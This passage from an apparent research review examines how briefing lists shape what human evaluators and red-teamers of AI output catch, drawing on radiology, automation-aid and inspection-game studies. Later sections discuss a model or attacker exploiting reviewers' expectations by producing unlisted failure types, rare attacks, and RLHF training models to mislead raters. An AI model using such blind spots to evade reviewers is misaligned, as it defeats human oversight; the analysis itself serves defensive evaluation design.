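A list could also cause misses by making an evaluator more likely to find a listed failure early, since she may then stop reading. Radiologists have for decades called a version of this problem satisfaction of search. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) defines it as people being less likely to detect another target in an image after finding one.

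In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Some faces were easy to see and others hard. Sixty people without medical training found 58% of the hard faces when the scene contained no other face, and 48% of the same faces when the scene also contained an easy one. Eighteen radiologists did the same task at a conference, and their rate fell from 69% to 50%.

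Part of such a gap can be an artefact of how it is calculated. In *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) point out that the usual calculation counts only scenes where people found the easy target first. This excludes scenes where the hard target was so visible that people found it before the easy one, so the remaining hard targets are harder than average. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this and still found a loss in both groups. After finding an easy face, lay participants found 46% of the hard ones, compared with an expected 55%, and radiologists found 47%, compared with an expected 66%.

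Early stopping seems to explain much of this loss. Lay participants who missed a hard face spent 16.5 seconds searching if they had found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face. People who usually kept searching longer after a first find also lost less (r = −0.32). According to Hollingworth and colleagues, an earlier review by Adamo and colleagues found only mixed support for early stopping, and better support for two other explanations, that a first find uses up attention or that it leads people to look for similar things.

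How an organisation should brief evaluators depends on why they miss a second failure. If they miss it because they stop after finding the first, the organisation can tell them to read to the end, and a list adds to the problem only by making the first find come sooner. If finding one failure makes them look for similar ones, reading the list might do the same before they have found anything. There is some evidence against this as a general effect. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) discusses a search experiment in which people who had found an item from one category became more likely to find an item from a different category.

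The harm from missing a second failure depends on what the evaluator does with the output. An evaluator who rejects any output containing a failure needs to find only one. But if she corrects the invented citation and sends the text on, the second failure is still in it. A rater who labels failures for training or for statistics will also undercount whichever type tends to be found second.

### What one kind of failure teaches about another

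Hands-on practice might broaden people's vigilance where a written list doesn't. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half of the students also met two faults for which the aid raised no alarm.

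In the main session, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another one a few faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students in the first group had apparently learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

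For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of the students in each training group acted on that diagnosis. Practice with silent failures had led students to check the system more often when no alarm was sounding, with about 19 requests for information a minute instead of 14. It did not make them check diagnoses more carefully, as both groups looked at about 60% of the readings needed to verify one. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, students who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

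People were therefore protected only against the kind of failure they had met, as in the seeded letter searches described earlier. They did not clearly get worse at the kind they hadn't practised in either case, although a study of 23 students could easily have missed a modest decline. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include every kind of failure the aid can produce, which is feasible for an aid with two functions but much harder for a language model.

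Even complete coverage would probably leave many errors undetected. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on such aids, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But the students' results suggest that experience can reduce one form of it.

### Checklists and marked passages

Evaluators may forget a list after a few outputs, so an organisation might make them work through it each time. Nartker and colleagues tested several ways of keeping a list in people's minds. Their volunteers memorised three exact pictures, such as one particular mug, and three categories, such as animals or hats, then searched displays of up to 12 objects for anything on their list. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) had introduced this task in *How did I miss that?* and found that people missed 36.6% of the category targets when these were rare,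 but only 3.6% of the exact pictures.

Everything in this task is on the list, so omissions from the list can't explain the misses. The misses show that people can still overlook a listed type if its description is loose. "Cites a paper that doesn't exist" is more like the picture of the mug, and "misleading framing" is more like a category. People recognised the category items when a red box drew attention to them, classifying 98% correctly, and missed them only when they had to search.

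Nartker and colleagues tried three remedies, with 11 or 12 people in each experiment:

| What people had to do | Category targets missed |
|---|---|
| Search with a reminder after every 10 displays | About 30%, no better than without reminders |
| Answer one question about the exact pictures, then one about the categories | 35% |
| Answer yes or no for each of the six items on the list | About 18% |

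The two-question version resembles a common kind of form that starts with specific checks and ends with "any other problems?" People spent just over 2 seconds on the specific question and about 1 second on the general one. They had done most of their searching before they reached the general question, and they did not take the second search seriously. Nartker and colleagues suggest trying the reverse order, because some clinicians told them they look at an image with no particular question in mind before reading why the patient came in. An evaluator could do the same by reading the output once before she opens the list. Nobody tested this in these experiments, but it is easy to try.

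The full checklist worked, but it took about 8.5 seconds per display, some of which was spent clicking, compared with about 3 seconds for the two questions. If an organisation has a fixed number of review hours, a checklist that nearly triples the time per output could reduce the total number of failures caught, because reviewers would check far fewer outputs. A checklist makes more sense where someone has to read every output anyway and a miss has serious consequences. Longer lists also take more time, and Nartker and colleagues expect that clinicians would rebel against answering a question about every possible finding.

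Another option is to mark suspicious passages in the output itself. Some surgical displays do something similar by overlaying the outlines of organs on the camera image. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. At least one of these problems was noticed by 12 of the 17 people using an ordinary display but only 1 of the 15 using the overlay, although the overlay group steered more accurately.

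In a later study, surgeons watched a video of an operation with or without an overlay, and the overlay made no difference to what they noticed. But of those who also had to count the movements of the instruments, 8% noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who just watched. The researchers think the overlay in the earlier experiment caused misses because it took effort to use. If that also holds for text, highlights that a reviewer can glance at should do less harm than highlights she has to accept or reject one by one.

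### When a list pays

An organisation can calculate how many unlisted failures evaluators could miss before a list reduces the total they catch. Suppose that 60 of every 100 failures are of listed types, and that evaluators without a list catch half of each kind, for a total of 50. With a list, they catch 70% of the listed types, which is 42 failures instead of 30. The total would then fall only if they missed more than 12 of the 20 unlisted failures they used to catch, which would cut their detection rate for unlisted types from 50% to below 20%.

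More generally, if s is the share of failures that are of listed types, g is the rise in their detection, and w is how harmful an average unlisted failure is compared with a listed one, then

largest tolerable fall in unlisted detection = (s × g) / ((1 − s) × w)

With s = 0.6, g = 20 points and w = 1, this gives the 30-point fall in the example. The table varies the share and the harm but keeps the gain at 20 points.

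| Share of failures that are listed | Equal harm | Unlisted 3 times as harmful | Unlisted 10 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 60% | 30 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90% | Any fall | Any fall | 18 points |

If 60% of failures are listed and unlisted failures are three times as harmful as listed ones, a 10-point fall in detection of unlisted failures cancels out the list's benefit. The best estimate of the fall in the code-review experiment by Spadini and colleagues is also 10 points. Their data are therefore fairly reassuring if all failures are about equally harmful, but they don't show whether a list helps overall if unlisted failures are much worse.

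The gain in detecting listed failures matters as much as the loss in detecting unlisted ones. Naming the null bugs that developers normally skip raised their detection by 50 points. A list with that effect would still be worthwhile if detection of unlisted failures fell by up to 25 points, even if those failures were three times as harmful. Naming corner cases raised their detection by about 13 points, which could be chance, and with that gain the limit would be only about 7 points. Listing what evaluators already check is therefore hard to justify, because it brings little gain and may still narrow their attention.

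Unlisted failures could well be more harmful than listed ones. Developers can build automatic filters for the types they know about, and an attacker who knows the list has a reason to exploit types that aren't on it. But some organisations list their worst failures first, in which case w could be below 1.

The listed types' share of failures is also easy to overestimate, because organisations usually learn about failures from the ones that evaluators catch. Suppose the list in the example lowers unlisted detection to 40%. Evaluators then catch 42 listed failures and 16 unlisted ones, so listed types make up 72% of the caught failures, although their true share is 60%. Using 72% would suggest that unlisted detection could fall by about 52 points, instead of 30, before the list reduced overall detection. A better estimate needs a sample of outputs that people have checked thoroughly without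 the list.

The formula leaves out two drawbacks of using a list: false alarms and checking time. It also assumes that evaluators apply the list correctly, but the people in Stringham's study applied descriptions to subjects that the descriptions didn't cover.

One way to limit neglect of unlisted failures is to give the list to only some evaluators. Hults and colleagues suggest that in medicine, a further review by people with different expectations or goals could reduce missed findings. For AI output, one reviewer could use the list while another reads the same output without it, though this requires a second reading.

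### Red-teamers choose where to search

A reviewer with a list still sees the whole output, so she can notice an unlisted failure by accident. A red-teamer, however, sees only the failures that her own prompts provoke. If her brief assigns her to known areas of harm, such as privacy or medical advice, she has less time to test other areas, so she neglects them even if her attention never narrows.

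On the other hand, a brief with assigned areas helps the team cover each area deliberately and makes results comparable across model versions. An open-ended brief may turn up new kinds of failure, but without assigned areas people may all begin with the same obvious attacks. The Google DeepMind hackathon described earlier had a fairly open-ended brief.

The best way to split sessions between listed and unlisted areas depends on how quickly sessions in each stop finding new failures. Suppose a model has 20 undiscovered failures in the listed areas and 20 elsewhere. A session in the listed areas has a 10% chance of finding each failure there, but a session elsewhere has only a 4% chance, because the red-teamer has less idea where to look. If an area has N failures and each session finds each one with probability q, then k independent sessions will find N × (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ) different failures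 on average. The table compares four ways of dividing 20 sessions.

| Sessions in listed areas | Sessions elsewhere | Different failures found | Value if those elsewhere count 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 19.9 | 31.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.5 | 35.7 |
| 0 | 20 | 11.2 | 33.5 |

In this invented example, red-teamers find an average of 2 failures in the first session in the listed areas and 0.8 in the first session elsewhere. Later sessions in the listed areas mostly turn up failures they have already found, so after nine sessions there, it is better to hold the next one elsewhere. If failures elsewhere count three times as much, it is better to start there. A real team would have to estimate its own numbers from how often its red-teamers report failures that colleagues have already found.

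Red-teamers can also use a list of known failures to avoid submitting them again. Asking them to find a failure that isn't on the list lets them build on earlier work without repeating it. The same instruction would make no sense for a reviewer, who has to catch known failures as well as new ones.

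## Can a model or attacker exploit what evaluators expect?

An outsider who tampers with a model's inputs, or a model that is working against its developers, can choose where failures occur. An opponent who knows that reviewers expect invented citations has a good reason to cause some other kind of failure.

Evaluators' expectations can also shape a model's failures without anyone intending it. Training on ratings penalises only the failures that raters catch, so a growing share of the remaining failures are kinds that raters don't look for. Keeping a briefing secret might hinder an attacker, but it doesn't prevent this effect, because the ratings already reflect what the briefing told raters to look for.

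### Inspection games

Game theorists began to study this problem in the 1960s, when governments needed ways to verify arms-control agreements. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line. He pointed out that the inspector must allow for the fact that the other side may have arranged the items to make a violation harder to detect. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, survey the field that grew out of such problems.

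A simple game of this kind has two failure types, A and B, that do equal harm. If a reviewer gives a share x of her attention to A, she catches a share x of the A failures and 1 − x of the B failures. In the past, 90% of the model's failures were of type A, so

share of ordinary failures caught = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)

In a simple example, 90% of ordinary failures are type A, the rest are type B, and a reviewer's chance of catching a failure equals the share of her attention she gives to its type. If she follows the base rate and gives all her attention to A, she catches 90% of ordinary failures, but she catches none from an opponent who knows this and switches to B. If she splits her attention evenly, she catches 50% whichever type the opponent picks. Any other split guarantees less, because the opponent can pick the type that gets less than half of her attention.

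Now suppose that B is three times as harmful as A. The evaluator misses an A failure with probability 1 − x, so each one does an average of 1 − x units of harm, and each B failure does 3x. The opponent picks whichever is larger, so the safest split sets 1 − x = 3x, which gives x = 1/4. She should give only a quarter of her attention to A, even though A made up 90% of past failures.

| Attention on A | Ordinary failures caught | Caught from an opponent who knows the split (equal harm) | Most harm per attack if B is 3 times as harmful |
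|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 80% | 74% | 20% | 2.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |

To get this guarantee, the reviewer has to move from full attention on A to an even split, which lowers the share of ordinary failures caught by 40 percentage points. If all failures are equally harmful, that is worthwhile only if an opponent chooses more than about 44% of them. If a chosen failure does 10 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 7%, and at 100 times it is 0.8%. People who rate everyday chatbot answers should therefore probably follow the base rate, but people who guard against sabotage probably shouldn't.

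Real attention is less all-or-nothing than in the game. In the code-review experiment by Spadini and colleagues, two thirds of the developers who had read a comment about a null bug still found the corner case, so an opponent who switched types would succeed less often than in the game. But the game also assumes, optimistically, that an opponent's B failures are no harder to spot than ordinary ones.

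### Random failures and chosen failures

A measured failure rate is a reasonable guide only if future failures occur in much the same places as before. An opponent can deliberately make them occur elsewhere, which can make both the failure rate and a reviewer's own error rate misleading.

AISI's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. This fraction depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a reviewer would misjudge 100 of the 10,000 questions that people normally ask. If she gets questions from this set at random, she is wrong 1% of the time. If an opponent who knows which questions she misjudges can choose half of what she sees, her ability stays the same but she is wrong just over half the time.

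Adding reviewers can correct random errors, but not errors that all the reviewers share. The post therefore looks for methods that would still work if people were wrong on any small set of questions.

Its main proposal is for debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and people answer some of the questions that come up. The system attacking the claim could overrule people's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions, and the claim would stand only if the argument for it survived. One commenter objected that a claim may depend on the answers to a few questions, a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so the attacking system could overrule every answer that mattered.

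It is also hard to choose ε when many questions have no answer key. A reply in the comments suggests having larger, more expert teams spend more time on the questions, or raising ε until the method stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second option, as acknowledged in the reply, sets the tolerance by what keeps the method useful rather than by what is safe.

Average detection is the right measure for evaluators of AI output if failures are random. If an opponent chooses the failures, the organisation needs to know the lowest detection rate among the types the opponent could use. For example, if 90% of ordinary failures are type A and the rest are type B, reviewers who catch 90% of type A and 10% of type B catch 82% of ordinary failures. They catch only 10% of the failures chosen by an opponent who knows which type they tend to miss.

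### When attacks are rare

An opponent can also benefit from attacking rarely. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with cyberattacks in 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy dropped increasingly steeply as the rate approached zero. Each person in the 1% condition saw only about three attacks, so individual scores must have been very rough. The experiment varied the attack rate, not what people knew about it in advance.

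As automated filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". They also consider whether an attacker could cause this on purpose.

The paradox applies to the share of attacks that people miss, not the number. By the threshold formula, a worker with d′ = 2 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad misses 38% of attacks when 20 of every 100 emails contain one, so about 8 get through. If a filter removes 19 of the 20, her miss rate rises to 88%, but only about 0.9 attacks get through on average, so the filter is still well worth having. Rarity therefore helps an opponent who needs only one success, such as a single act of sabotage, much more than one who needs many.

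### What training leaves behind

An invented example illustrates the effect of training a model on ratings. Suppose 1,000 of the model's outputs contain 90 failures of a type on the raters' list and 10 of an unlisted type. Suppose also that raters catch 80% of the listed failures and 20% of the unlisted ones, and that each round of training reduces each type by the share raters catch.

| Rounds of training | Listed failures | Unlisted failures | Share of all failures caught | Failures missed |
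|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 74% | 26 |
| 1 | 18 | 8 | 62% | 10 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 42% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 27% | 4.2 |

The model improves every round, and the number of missed failures falls. But raters who began by catching three quarters of the failures now catch about a quarter, although their skill and the list haven't changed. The organisation may not notice, because the list still seems to cover the main problem. After two rounds, 64% of the remaining failures are unlisted, but 69% of the failures raters catch are listed.

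In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI-written research. They expect training for human approval to concentrate the remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the model has no hidden aims. They also expect models to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, which reviewers may not think to check for even when the mistakes are easy to correct. They don't measure these effects, and they say that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch.

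An experiment in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) provides some support. Researchers trained a model on people's overall preferences between answers. It made far fewer factual errors than the model they started from, but more errors of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. This shows that other failures can become more common while training reduces one kind, which is worse than the example assumes. It doesn't show that raters overlooked these errors, because they may have noticed them but cared more about facts. A model trained on separate feedback for different kinds of error did better on every kind, so asking raters about each type separately may help.

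The most direct and most disputed evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on ratings. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer about a long story or 10 minutes to judge a program. Their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65% after one kind of training and from 47% to 70% after another.

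Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the set-up. During training, the model was given stories cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The automatic grader that stood in for human raters wasn't given the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When the critics gave the model and the grader the full story, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't use human evaluators.

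In the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that shortened inputs are common in such training, and that real raters also lack the time to check long documents. The critics agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The size of the original effect is unreliable, but both sides' arguments support letting whoever grades the output check it against its source.

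### Secret and varied briefings

The simplest defence against an opponent is to keep the failure rates and the list confidential. In the game with equal harm, an opponent who doesn't know the reviewer's plan and picks a type at random fails half the time, even if the reviewer gives all her attention to A. An opponent who knows she is doing this never fails. Secrecy therefore helps a reviewer who follows the base rate, but not one who splits her attention evenly, because knowing about an even split doesn't help the opponent.

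It is also hard to keep what reviewers expect secret, because developers publish much of what they know about their models' failures, and an opponent can guess that reviewers look for the common ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether confidential briefings help people catch deliberate failures in AI output.

Inspection games suggest a different policy, in which the inspector announces a random plan but not whom she will check. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates the random part with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, so that a fare-dodger pays as much on average as an honest passenger. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that share is 5%. The paper also shows, in an arms-control version, that an inspector who credibly announces a suitable plan can deter violations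 altogether. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the idea to a series of inspections. The inspector commits to the same random schedule she would use without announcing it, and the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

Deterrence works only if getting caught is costly. In the simplest version of Avenhaus's arms-control game, violating the rules doesn't pay if

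chance of a miss < penalty / (penalty + gain)

where the gain is what the violator gets by escaping detection. If the gain is four times the penalty, the inspector must miss fewer than 20% of violations. An anonymous attacker faces almost no penalty, so almost no reviewer could be good enough to deter one. It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for a model. Announcing the plan is therefore less useful in AI evaluation than in arms control, but choosing at random what to check still makes sense.

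A field experiment supports making checks unpredictable. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran a randomised trial of audits of vendors who sold illegal fish in Chile, and sent undercover shoppers to track sales daily. Audits were less effective when they followed a predictable schedule, and also when they were frequent. According to a Cato Institute brief on the trial, also titled *Slippery Fish*, the researchers had increased the frequency to stop sales from shifting to other days or nearby markets, but the extra audits apparently helped vendors learn the routine faster. The trial varied when inspectors came, not what they looked for, so it is only indirect evidence about briefings.

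Giving reviewers different briefings and assigning outputs to them at random would make the search unpredictable. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003) found that whether an inspector should concentrate on one country or spread effort over several depends on how detection rises with effort. The same reasoning should apply to failure types. If full attention catches every failure of a type but half attention catches only 20%, a reviewer who looks for both of two types catches 20% of each, while one who looks for a single type, chosen at random, catches 50% on average. If half attention catches 70%, looking for both types is better.

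Porter and Votta (1994) tested something close to varied briefings in software review. They gave each reviewer of a software specification a procedure for finding one class of defect. These reviewers found a larger share of the defects than reviewers who used a general checklist or no set method. The experiment supports using varied briefings to cover more types of defect, but it didn't test them against an opponent, because nobody had chosen the defects to get past the reviewers.

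Varied briefings could also make training slower to select for failures that raters miss. In the earlier example, suppose half the raters get a list that names the other type, so that the raters as a group catch 50% of each type on average. At first they miss 50 failures instead of 26. But training reduces both types equally, and after four rounds they miss 3.1, compared with 3.3 under the fixed list. The gap then widens. An organisation that expects to train a model only once or twice would do better with the fixed list.

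### Open search and updated lists

A less drastic option is to reserve some effort for failures that aren't on the list. In the game, a reviewer who gives 20% of their attention to type B catches 74% of ordinary failures instead of 90%, but is guaranteed to catch at least 20% of an opponent's failures.

Loosely related evidence suggests that a second check finds more errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed translations in which they, another person or an automatic system had already marked errors. A main benefit was finding errors missed the first time. Raters changed their own marks least and an automatic system's most, so it may be better to have someone else do the second check. But the raters could see the earlier marks, so they weren't searching from scratch, and the errors were ordinary translation errors.

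Updating the list has the clearest benefit in the training example, though it has not been tested directly either. If the organisation lists the other type after two rounds, raters miss 4.2 failures instead of 5.8. If it then switches back after the next round, they miss 1.6 instead of 4.2. The organisation could use the thorough checks described earlier, done without a list, to decide when to switch. When there may be an opponent, it should also avoid updating on a fixed timetable, because an opponent could learn the timetable, just as the fish vendors learned the audit schedule.
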